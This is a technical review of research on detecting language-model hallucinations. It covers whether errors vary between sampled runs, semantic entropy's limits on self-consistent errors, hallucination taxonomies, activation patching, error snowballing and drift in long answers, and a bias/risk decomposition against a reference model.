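The best version raises the AUROC by 0.05, but ordinary training accounts for about half of that gain. Training on paraphrases can also reduce accuracy, which the averages partly hide. The Llama model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 69% to 61%, although ordinary training lowered it further, to 56%. Preference training alone produced most of the improvement in detection without lowering average accuracy.

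Li and colleagues also set the entropy threshold so that 80% of correct answers passed, and measured the share of hallucinations that also passed. Training on paraphrases cut this share from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD and from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. Some of the reduction may come from a change in which questions the model gets wrong, because the researchers graded each model on its own answers. If training adds high-entropy errors on questions the model used to get right, those errors are easy to detect and lower the share.

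Even so, the result suggests that some apparently stable errors aren't firmly learned. The model had alternatives, but its usual way of answering hid them. The training brought them out better than sampling at a higher temperature did. The same method should do little for a falsehood that the model has learned as firmly as a fact, because the model would just paraphrase it.

### Whether a model can learn to predict its own errors

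A developer could train a model to estimate its chance of being right, rather than make its answers vary. In principle, the model could then learn to give low confidence on questions it always gets wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested what models learn from this training.

They used ten models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They defined consistency as

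1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the options and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. If a model gives a probability of 0.97 to one wrong option out of four and 0.01 to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

The researchers first asked each model to state its chance of being right, and these estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). They then trained the models, together with a formula that reads a hidden state, to predict accuracy before answering. The correlation rose to 0.73 on topics excluded from training.

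That improvement came from confidence tracking accuracy more closely in some tests and consistency more closely in others. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one Qwen model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical topics not covered in training, the figures were 0.81 and 0.94. The model had high confidence on many medical questions where its accuracy was near zero, because it reliably chose the same wrong option. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when the researchers tested them on science or medicine.

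Yax and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways a model can assess itself. It can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any subject, so that skill carries over to new questions. To identify which subjects it gets wrong, it needs a record of its past results, as an outside observer would, and that record helps only with similar questions. They conclude that errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside".

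This makes learned confidence less useful for detecting stable errors. On questions similar to the training data, it can flag an error that the model always makes, but the developer already has correct answers to questions like these. On less similar questions, it estimates consistency with less compute than repeated sampling and misses the same errors.

The conclusion may still be too pessimistic. Tan and colleagues' probe reached 0.75 on self-consistent errors from a question set it hadn't trained on, which a pure measure of consistency couldn't do. Two differences from Yax and colleagues' experiments could explain its success. The probe read the hidden state after the model had answered, while Yax and colleagues' models had to predict their accuracy beforehand. The errors in its training examples were also all self-consistent, so it couldn't succeed by recognising inconsistency. Training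 on mixed errors favours learning the easier signal first, and Yax and colleagues saw consistency tracking emerge early in training. They also tested only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning.

### How many errors are out of reach

Those who favour instability measures can reply that they never promised to catch systematic errors, which Farquhar and colleagues list among the limits of semantic entropy. A detector that catches most of the errors that vary is still useful, and in several of these experiments most errors did vary. But the studies count different things:

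| Study | Errors counted | Share out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* | errors on known questions | 10–40% confident |
| *HACK* | errors on known questions, everyday prompts | 9–43% confident |
| Li and colleagues, pilot | all errors on SQuAD | about 12% identical in ten runs |
| Li and colleagues, before training | all errors on SQuAD and NQ-Open | 30% and 34% missed when 80% of right answers pass |
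| Li and colleagues, after training on paraphrases | all errors on SQuAD and NQ-Open | 22% and 19% missed at the same setting |

Yax and colleagues don't report how many errors are stable. The misses in the last two rows include both stable errors and errors that vary a little, but no more than many right answers do.

The large percentages in the first two rows come from a small group of errors. In *HACK*, the Mistral model answered 64.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts (the known questions) and 31.8% in none (the unknown questions). With everyday prompts, it got about 5% of the known questions wrong, or about 3% of all questions. If it also got the unknown questions wrong under those prompts, errors on known questions made up about 9% of all its errors. Between 11% and 18% of the errors on known questions were confident, or 1–2% of all its errors. The Natural Questions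 figures give a similar result.

Stable errors may still be common. Simhi and colleagues excluded questions that the model couldn't answer, because a confident error there might reflect a falsehood it had learned. Those questions account for most of the model's errors, including any that come from learned falsehoods.

The reply also weakens if the trend Tan and colleagues found continues. A detector's AUROC on a mixture of errors is the weighted average of its AUROCs on each kind. Using Tan and colleagues' averages, semantic entropy would score about 0.78 if a quarter of a model's errors were self-consistent, and 0.67 if half were. A larger model could therefore make fewer mistakes while semantic entropy became worse at finding them. The largest model they compared was a 72-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the trend may not hold for the most capable models of 2026.

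## Which kinds of hallucination vary between runs

Estimates of how often models repeat their errors differ partly because researchers provoke different kinds of error. A model may hallucinate when someone asks about an obscure date or a treaty that never existed, or supplies a passage that contradicts itself. There is little reason to expect these errors to vary equally from run to run. Researchers classify hallucinations in several ways, but they designed most of these schemes to describe errors, and few experiments have sampled the same prompts repeatedly to compare how much each kind varies.

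### Errors sorted by what they contradict

One influential distinction comes from tasks such as summarising, where the model has a source text to follow. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Suppose an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has started testing a Covid-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025). Extrinsic hallucinations can be true, because a model sometimes adds correct background knowledge.

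Additions may vary more between runs than contradictions, because a contradiction involves misreading a sentence that is the same in every run, while an addition has no source text to constrain it. This is only an inference from the definitions, which describe how an output relates to its source. A detail that the model learned in training could appear as an addition in every summary.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader scheme because chatbots often answer without a source. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world or can't be verified. The survey calls it a factual contradiction if a model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone, and a factual fabrication if it claims that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from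 the user's instructions, the text the user supplied, or the model's own reasoning, as when a model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

Factual contradictions seem to be the most common of these. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) sorts the errors of a 9-billion-parameter Arabic model in a similar way and finds that 58.9% are factual contradictions, 27.4% are inconsistencies with the context and 11.1% are fabrications.

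Classifying an error as a factual contradiction does little to predict whether it will recur, because the category includes both popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time, and answers like the one about sotorasib, which change from run to run. The causes that Huang and colleagues list are more useful for predicting this. Falsehoods that recur in the training data should lead to stable errors, and facts too rare or too recent for the model to have learned should lead to guesses that vary. Sampling at a high temperature also causes errors, which should rarely recur.

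### Errors sorted by their origin in the training data

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, tried to trace individual hallucinations to their causes. They collected about 150,000 outputs from 14 models on nine tasks, then searched large collections of training text for the facts that the models had got wrong. They sort errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data.
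- Type B: a false version was in the training data, or a true statement that misleads out of context.
- Type C: neither was there, and the model overgeneralised.

An error can belong to both A and B, since web text contains both Barack Obama's real birthplace and the conspiracy theory about it.

The mix of types depended on the task. Models writing Python programs sometimes imported packages that don't exist, but 38% to 72% of the invented names, depending on the model, appeared in the training text. Some were the names of files in a programmer's own project or of parts of another package, which makes them Type B errors. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the training text usually contained the right one (Type A). When they described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had little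 to copy.

Type B errors should be stable, because the model has learned a falsehood. Type C errors should vary, because nothing in the training text favours one invention over another. Type A errors could be stable or vary. Simhi and colleagues found confident errors on questions a model could answer, which suggests that some are stable. These are all inferences, because Ravichander and colleagues compared outputs with training text, not with further outputs from the same prompt. Their attributions are also uncertain. Of the models whose package names they traced, only OLMo has public training data, so they searched substitute collections for the others. Finding a generic name such as "my_class" in billions of words also doesn't show that a model copied it from there.

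The same researchers found that, of 100 hallucinated statements in summaries from the better models, 83 misrepresented the source and 17 added something to it. If the misrepresentations stay the same between runs, repeated sampling would miss most of the errors in summaries.

### Confabulations

Farquhar and colleagues classify errors by whether they are unstable. They define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws.

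Confabulations vary between runs by definition, so no experiment could show that they are stable. Experiments can still show which recognisable kinds of hallucination consist mostly of confabulations.

The word "confabulation" causes confusion because Akarlar uses it for any hallucination about something that doesn't exist, whether or not the hallucination varies between runs. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* adopts the definition of Farquhar and colleagues but also treats "fabrication" as a synonym in short question answering. In Akarlar's experiments, the model hallucinated most consistently on prompts about invented things, so it would be a mistake to combine these usages and conclude that inventions vary by definition. Below, "confabulation" has the meaning used by Farquhar and colleagues.

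### Missing facts and misleading passages

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested different kinds of hallucination by sampling ten answers per question from six open models at temperature 1 and computing semantic entropy. One group of questions, some about things that never existed, tested what the models knew. The other group tested whether the models could follow a passage that lacked the answer, contradicted itself or contradicted well-known facts.

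Semantic entropy was the best detector of errors in the first group and did poorly in the second. For passages that contradict themselves, Hajji and colleagues give detailed results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 |
| EigenScore | 0.47 |
| Average entropy of the token probabilities | 0.51 |
| Token probabilities combined with attention to the previous token | 0.71 |
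| Token probabilities combined with attention to the input | 0.72 |

The measures in the last two rows need only one run. At each token, they combine the token's probability with the confidence carried over from the previous token, and the model's attention determines how much carries over. Hajji and colleagues tuned this combination on the same benchmarks, so 0.72 is probably a little too high. The tuning doesn't explain the low scores for disagreement between runs.

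They conclude that models give varying answers when they lack a fact and consistent answers when the input is contradictory. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because an AUROC near 0.5 means that wrong answers vary about as much as right ones, and both could vary a lot. If a model picked at random between two dates in a passage, its answers would be highly unstable, but semantic entropy would still have an AUROC of 0.5 if the model's correct answers to other questions were equally unstable. To show that the errors are stable, the researchers would have to report the entropy itself. Bera and colleagues provide some support for the second claim, since they found that a Mistral model consistently invented answers to questions that a passage didn't answer.

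Disagreement between runs seems to be a much better sign of missing knowledge than of misuse of a supplied passage. The results don't show that contradictions are stable and additions vary, because papers classify these errors differently. Under the 2022 survey's definition, an invented answer to a question that the passage doesn't cover is an addition, and therefore extrinsic. Hajji and colleagues count it as intrinsic because they define extrinsic hallucinations by what was in the training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* combines both definitions in a single sentence.

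Different kinds of hallucination can produce opposite signals within a single run. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) measured how widely a model's attention spreads over the text. Hallucinations were associated with overly concentrated attention in HaluEval and overly diffuse attention in MedHallu, a medical benchmark. A score designed to detect hallucinations on one benchmark would therefore tend to rate hallucinated answers on the other as less suspect than correct ones.

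### Twenty runs on each of 61 prompts

Akarlar gave the small Qwen2.5-1.5B model 61 unfinished sentences and questions in six categories, and sampled 20 outputs for each at temperature 0.7. A program labelled an output correct or hallucinated if it contained certain words, and "other" if it contained none of them. Akarlar calls a prompt bifurcating if it produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated outputs. The figures below are calculated from the results for individual prompts:

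| Category | Prompts | Bifurcating | Hallucinated in all 20 runs | Correct runs | Hallucinated runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | 22 | 8 | 8 | 9% | 89% | 2% |
| False premises | 14 | 12 | 1 | 34% | 50% | 17% |
| Facts | 14 | 4 | 0 | 16% | 23% | 61% |
| Common misconceptions | 3 | 1 | 0 | 82% | 12% | 7% |
| Chained reasoning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 0 | 55% | 9% | 36% |

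Akarlar's own summary differs slightly. It lists 13 false-premise prompts as bifurcating, but one of them produced only one hallucination. It also lists nine invented-entity prompts as always hallucinated, but one of them produced 19 hallucinations and one output labelled "other". The summary gives a total of 13 always-hallucinated prompts, but only nine prompts produced hallucinations in all 20 runs.

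On either count, hallucination clearly varied more between runs for false premises than for invented entities. The model gave both true and false outputs for 13 of the 14 false-premise prompts. One of these begins "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe". In ten runs the model gave a correct response, such as pointing out the mistake, and in the other ten it accepted the premise, for example by describing the river's effect on the regional climate. The only false premise it never corrected was that Shakespeare wrote *Don Quixote*. When a prompt mentioned the fictitious Treaty of Borgovia, the model hallucinated in all 20 runs.

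According to Akarlar, the model has learned the truth about the Amazon, which competes with the false premise, and which one prevails depends on chance. The model has learned nothing about the Treaty of Borgovia that could compete with an invented answer.

However, the labels record only whether the model hallucinated. Twenty runs on the treaty could contain twenty different dates, in which case the content would be as unstable as possible:

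| Prompt | Labels | Entropy of the labels | Semantic entropy if every invention differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Borgovia | 20 hallucinated | 0 | 3.00 |

Answers to the Amazon prompt split evenly between correct and hallucinated, so the entropy of their labels is 0.69. The treaty prompt therefore looks more stable than the Amazon prompt when measured by labels, but it could look far less stable when measured by comparing the meanings of the answers.

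This distinction may explain why Akarlar's results seem to conflict with those of Hajji and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy works well on questions that include nonexistent things. A model may reliably invent something different each time. Neither experiment measured both how often the model hallucinated and how much its inventions varied on the same prompts, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

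The labels are even less useful for ordinary facts, where 61% of the runs fell under "other". For a prompt about the 23rd US president, the program labeled three outputs as hallucinations, 17 as "other" and none as correct. A wrong name that wasn't on the program's list would probably count as "other", so the hallucination label may miss the kind of guesses that ought to vary most. The experiment also can't show whether misconceptions are stable, because it included only three and the model mostly answered correctly.

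### What activation patching shows

Akarlar then tested whether hidden states determine which way a run goes, using activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. Each patch changed one of the model's 28 layers just after the first sampled token. Akarlar ran three trials per layer on each of eight bifurcating prompts.

| State copied | Intended effect | Success at the best layer | Average over all layers |
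|---|---|---|---|
| From a hallucinated run into a correct one | make the output false | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| From a correct run into a hallucinated one | make the output correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

Copying a state from a correct run of a different prompt, or from another hallucinated run of the same prompt, corrected 12.5% of runs, close to the 10.4% corrected by sampling again.

Akarlar interprets this asymmetry using attractors, a concept from dynamical systems. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system tends to settle into, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. A marble dropped anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls to the bottom, so the bottom is the attractor and the inside is its basin. On this account, a single push can move a correct run into the hallucination basin, but moving it back out takes a sustained push. Runs on false-premise prompts start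 near the boundary between two basins, while runs on prompts about invented entities mostly have only the hallucination basin to settle into.

The patching results are too noisy to support all of this. Each layer had only 24 trials, and Akarlar did not correct for choosing the best of 28 layers. If every layer had the same true correction rate, equal to the 16.0% average, and the layers' results were independent, at least one layer would still reach 33.3% by chance about 55% of the time. A similar calculation for the 87.5% gives about 58%.

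The results are noisy, even when the same setting is measured repeatedly. At layer 20, copying a hallucinated state made the output false in 87.5% of trials in one experiment and 58.3% in another. Copying a correct state into a hallucinated run at that layer succeeded in 12.5%, 20.8% or 29.2% of trials, depending on the experiment. Akarlar reports that patching four tokens in a row raised the success rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, and takes this as evidence that escaping a hallucination requires sustained intervention. The increase would have been only 4.1 percentage points if the comparison had started from 29.2%.

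The difference between the two averages is too large to be noise, but it may not be evidence about basins. The chosen prompts seem to have favoured hallucination already, since only 10.4% of fresh runs were correct. If a patch merely disrupted a run and left the result to the prompt's usual odds, most correct runs would turn false and few hallucinated runs would turn correct, which is the pattern Akarlar found. In the original 20 runs, even the eight bifurcating prompts with the fewest correct outputs averaged 16% correct, which matches the average success rate of the corrections, so the typical patch may have had no corrective effect.

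The test would be more convincing if Akarlar used prompts that split evenly, like the one about the Amazon, and patched correct runs with states from other correct runs to measure how much harm patching does by itself. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory, recommends at least 100 trials per condition, and notes that larger models or models trained to follow instructions may behave differently.

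### What the prompt reveals before the first word

Akarlar also tried to predict each prompt's hallucination rate before the model had written anything, by applying a linear formula to the hidden state at the prompt's last token. For each prompt, Akarlar fitted the formula to the other 60. At the best layer, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.776. None of 1,000 shuffles of the rates produced a correlation that high.

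Most of this success comes from identifying the prompt's category. Within categories, the correlation was −0.05 for invented entities, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for facts, none statistically significant. The category alone predicts the rates better than the hidden state. Predicting each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts in its category gives a correlation of 0.84, calculated from Akarlar's published results.

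The finding still supports the idea that the kind of question affects how likely a model is to hallucinate, and that the hidden state reflects it. It doesn't help a developer tell which of two questions about invented treaties is riskier. The prediction also doesn't measure instability, because a prompt that produces hallucinations in half its runs gets a middling prediction, while prompts that produce them most consistently get the highest.

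Akarlar divided the hidden states into five clusters and interpreted each one. The false-premise prompts, apart from the one about *Don Quixote*, formed a cluster with a hallucination rate of 46%, and most of the invented-entity prompts fell into another with a rate of 83%. The "retrieval" cluster, which had the lowest rate (7%), contained six factual prompts. These appear to be the six about US presidents, on which only 2 of 120 outputs were correct and 109 were labelled "other". The low hallucination rate therefore probably reflects the word list and is not evidence that such prompts are safe.

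### Tasks with one valid answer and tasks with many

Cherukuri and Varshney define basins differently. They feed a model about 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "The" or "Hello", and average the resulting hidden states at each layer. Their hallucination basin is the region within some distance r of that average. If each later layer multiplies the distance by at most a factor α that is less than 1, a state that enters the basin is within

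α^k × r

of the centre after k more layers. With α = 0.9 and ten layers, the maximum distance falls to 0.35r. The state then carries little information about the prompt, so the model writes something fluent that doesn't depend on the question.

The expected pattern depends on how many answers are valid. When a question has one valid answer, hallucinated states should gather near the centre, while states for true answers stay spread out. A summary has many valid versions, so both kinds of state should be spread out. Misconceptions come from confident memories, so their states should overlap with those of true answers.

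To test this, Cherukuri and Varshney divided the variance of the true states by the variance of the hallucinated ones. They also measured how well a state's distance from the average true state and the average hallucinated state separates the two kinds:

| Task | Variance ratio | AUROC, models with 1–3 billion parameters | AUROC, models with 7–8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with one valid answer (HaluEval, MuSiQue) | 1.8–10.0 | 0.73–1.00 | 0.57 and 0.70 (HaluEval only) |
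| Summaries | 1.0–1.5 | 0.51–0.68 | not tested |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 1.2–1.4 | 0.61–0.77 | 0.94 for both |

The smaller models' results fit the predictions fairly well, but the larger models' results were the reverse of what was predicted: misconceptions were easy to separate from true answers, and questions with one valid answer were hard. The smaller models also did worse than predicted on FEVER, a set of claims to be judged true or false. Cherukuri and Varshney count it among the tasks with one valid answer, which should have been easy, but the smaller models' AUROCs on it were only 0.52 to 0.73.

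The perfect scores on MuSiQue are suspicious too. They come from the models' first few layers, which do little processing of the text. The prompt templates place an answer from the dataset after the question, so a consistent difference in wording between true and false answers could explain the scores.

Their theorem about the variance ratio doesn't account for the pattern either. It states that

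variance ratio ≥ C × log(number of valid answers + 1),

so the lower bound rises with the number of valid answers. The measured ratios were highest where there was only one. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because in the proof C depends partly on how the hallucinated states spread, which can differ between tasks. But if C is free to change, the theorem doesn't predict which tasks will have the higher ratio.

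Their intervention, which pushed hidden states towards the average hallucinated state, is also weak evidence of a basin. They used only five prompts and measured the effect with a classifier trained to recognise hallucinated states. Pushing a state towards that average would probably raise the classifier's score whether or not the text became less accurate.

Even if the account is right, it doesn't explain which hallucinations vary between runs. The variances measure how hidden states differ across questions, and Cherukuri and Varshney didn't measure how much repeated answers to one question differ. A model whose hidden states cluster tightly could give either stable or unstable answers. Suppose someone asks when a little-known composer died, and the model's hidden state loses most of the information about who the composer was. The model might then give dozens of years similar probabilities,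 so its answer would change from run to run even though its internal condition was stable.

The table separates what experiments have tested from what follows only from the definitions.

| Kind of hallucination | Expected variation between runs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at a fact the model hasn't learned | high | tested: semantic entropy works well on questions of this kind in Farquhar and colleagues and Hajji and colleagues |
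| Invention about something that doesn't exist | the model nearly always invents something, but the details may differ | partly tested: Akarlar for the rate of hallucination, Hajji and colleagues for disagreement in meaning |
| Acceptance of a false premise | high: the model accepts it in some runs and corrects it in others | tested on one small model: 13 of Akarlar's 14 prompts produced both results |
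| Misuse of a supplied passage | probably low | indirect: semantic entropy does poorly in Hajji and colleagues, who don't report how much the answers vary |
| Falsehood learned from training data (Type B) | low | inferred from the definition in Ravichander and colleagues, who didn't sample repeatedly |
| Error despite the right fact in training data (Type A) | could be high or low | inferred; some errors on questions a model can answer are confident |
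| Overgeneralisation with no basis in training data (Type C) | high | inferred from the definition |

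## Whether instability tracks factual drift in long answers

A biography or report may contain dozens of claims, and the later ones can be less accurate than the earlier ones. The two main explanations are that the model builds on an earlier mistake, or that it runs out of well-learned facts and starts to guess. Guessing should produce different details in different runs, while building on a mistake may make the output more consistent.

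### Mistakes that build on earlier ones

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described models that justify a wrong answer with further false claims, including ones they can recognise as false when asked separately. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, the colleges that US senators attended, and routes between cities. The models nearly always began with yes or no and then justified it. GPT-4 wrongly said that 10733 isn't prime, claiming that it equals 3 × 3577. In a new conversation, it correctly said that 10733 isn't divisible by 3.

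ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 83%. When asked separately about the false claims in those answers, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. On the prime number questions, a tendency to answer no could explain both the wrong answers and the correct checks. It can't explain the results on the senator and route questions, where the models first wrongly answered yes and then correctly answered no.

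Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 only changed GPT-4's error rate from 83% to 82%, so random sampling wasn't the cause of these errors. With an error rate that high, two runs of the same question must give the same yes-or-no answer at least 70% of the time on average. The invented justifications might still differ between runs, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure that. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering cut the error rates to 9% and 4%, so answering before reasoning probably caused most of the mistakes.

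### Accuracy that falls as an answer proceeds

"Semantic drift" is an older term for text that becomes less relevant, coherent or true as it goes on. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, proposed a way to measure it. They divide an answer into individual facts, check each one, and try every point at which the answer could be split in two. For each split they compute

score = ½ × (share of earlier facts that are true + share of later facts that are false),

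and they keep the highest result. An answer that is entirely true up to some point and entirely false afterwards scores 1. In 500 biographies by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average was 0.78. Other models, from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4, averaged between 0.76 and 0.79.

These scores look high partly because the method keeps the best split. The Llama biographies averaged 44 facts, about 45% of them true. If the first fact is true and the others come in random order, a split after the first fact already gives ½ × (1 + 0.56) = 0.78. Shuffling the facts gives more convincing evidence of drift. In more than 40% of the biographies, the true facts were concentrated near the start in a way that random ordering would rarely produce. The drift is therefore real, but it often begins very early. In 37% of the biographies, the best split fell within the first tenth of the facts.

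GPT-4o drifts less. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had it write biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia and Google results. Accuracy was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. Asking for 500 words instead of 100 lowered overall accuracy from 94.5% to 90.5%.

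### Whether early mistakes cause later ones

To test whether errors spread, Zhao and colleagues changed facts in the first sentence of each biography, such as the subject's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point in the second sentence, and it rose from 90.8% to 91.2% across everything after the first sentence. In the unaltered biographies, a claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false, with a correlation of about 0.1. The correlation disappeared for claims further apart.

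The length of the preceding text made almost no difference either. A 200-word section on the subject's career was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on early life. But GPT-4o was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate when it wrote 400 words on a single topic than when it wrote 200 words on each of two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then adds less reliable details.

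A wrong date of birth is a weak test of snowballing, though, because little of the text that follows depends on it. By contrast, a model that says a prime number isn't prime can only justify its answer with something false. The biographies therefore show only that a planted error doesn't always spread.

Errors spread more readily in a task that repeats the same operation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one at turn 100. The researchers graded only the latest addition, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn didn't count as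 a new error. Increasing model size didn't reduce the effect, but models that reasoned before replying were largely unaffected.

Planted mistakes can also make a model's answers more stable. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions into a conversation as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. After ten planted mistakes, 75–99% of the wrong answers from seven small models repeated the planted one. The researchers also sampled 50 answers to each of 50 questions and measured the entropy of the chosen options (four equally likely options would give 2 bits). For one 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, entropy fell from 0.86 bits without planted answers to 0.46 after two, 0.20 after five and zero after ten. All seven models had lower entropy after ten planted answers than without any.

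A long answer doesn't usually repeat one mistake ten times, so the effect within a single answer is probably weaker. But the experiment shows that a model can become less accurate and more consistent at the same time.

### Comparing a model with a stronger one

A July 2026 study tries to separate what a model doesn't know from the damage done when it happens to pick a bad token. It compares the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger reference model reading the same text. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to token x and r(x) the probability that the reference gives to it. The disagreement is

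δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln r(x),

which is positive when the model rates the token more highly than the reference does. Averaging δ over the tokens that the model might write gives the mean disagreement, μ:

μ = Σ p(x) δ(x).

Mathematicians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The variance V measures how widely δ ranges around its mean. Multiplying out the square gives

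V = Σ p(x) (δ(x) − μ)² = Σ p(x) δ(x)² − 2μ Σ p(x) δ(x) + μ² = Σ p(x) δ(x)² − μ²,

because the sum in the middle term is μ. Rearranging,

Σ p(x) δ(x)² = μ² + V.

The left side is the second moment, or average squared disagreement. The study calls μ "bias" and V "risk". These examples with two possible tokens show how the two parts differ:

| Model | Reference | Model's entropy | Squared bias (μ²) | Risk (V) |
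|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 5.30 | 0 |

The model's probabilities are the same in the second and third rows, but the risk is 0 in the second and 2.00 in the third. Calculating the risk requires the reference model, so a developer can't recover it from the model's own entropy alone. In the third row, the model usually picks the token that is most likely under the reference, but one time in ten it picks one that the reference gives almost no probability. In the last row, which resembles a stable error, the model always picks a token that is unlikely under the reference, so the bias is large and the risk is 0.

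V contains the variance of ln p(x), which depends only on the model's probabilities, so the study goes too far when it argues that no component of risk can be computed from the model alone. The reference is another language model, usually a larger one from the same family. If both have learned the same falsehood, bias and risk can both be close to zero.

As model size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the share of the average squared disagreement with the reference that came from risk rose from 31% to 49%. By this measure, occasional bad draws account for a larger share of the disagreement in larger models.

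### What happens when a false claim begins

The study had models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families write long answers, and used Claude with web search to label each claim supported or unsupported. It then measured entropy and risk around the first token of the first unsupported claim. In the table, "after" is the level at which each measure settled, and the half-life is the number of tokens before half of the temporary rise disappeared. The table gives the square root of risk, which has the same unit as entropy.

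| Qwen3 model | Entropy: before, peak, after | Half-life | Root of risk: before, peak, after | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.01, 2.68, 1.46 | 0.6 | 1.59, 2.83, 1.59 | 3.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.47, 1.48, 0.65 | 0.9 | 1.06, 2.37, 1.12 | 4.1 |
| 4 billion | 0.42, 1.25, 0.53 | 0.7 | 0.84, 1.96, 0.88 | 4.6 |
| 8 billion | 0.57, 1.39, 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.75, 1.51, 0.82 | 4.4 |

Entropy more than doubles at the start of a false claim, then loses half of that rise within one token. The risk of picking a token inconsistent with the reference takes several times as long to fade. The model therefore looks confident again while this risk is still raised.

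However, risk persists for only a few words. Once both measures have settled, entropy is 11–45% above its earlier level, while the root of risk is at most 9% above. When the reference was DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from another family, the half-life of risk fell to about 1.5 tokens on average, compared with 0.4 for entropy. Risk still had the longer half-life, but the length of the effect depends on the reference.

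*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) independently reports a similar result for entropy. The experiment used answers from three Llama 2 models and a Mistral model, in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. Entropy separated the first token of these passages from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens in the same passage the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. Part of the first-token result may be unrelated to falsehood, because the first token of a name or date is hard to predict even when the claim is true, and the comparison included easily predicted tokens such as "the". The first-token signal also varied a lot between answers.

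### Whether one false claim leads to another

The July 2026 study also counted how often a false claim followed a true one and how often it followed another false one. Some topics are simply unfamiliar to a model, which would make false claims cluster in certain answers. To limit this problem, the counts below include only answers that contain both true and false claims:

| Qwen3 model | Next claim false, after a true one | Next claim false, after a false one | Ratio | Difference |
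|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises with model size, which the study describes as larger models snowballing faster. But the difference hardly changes after the smallest model. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, larger models make fewer false claims after both true and false ones, and the ratio rises because of the drop after true ones.

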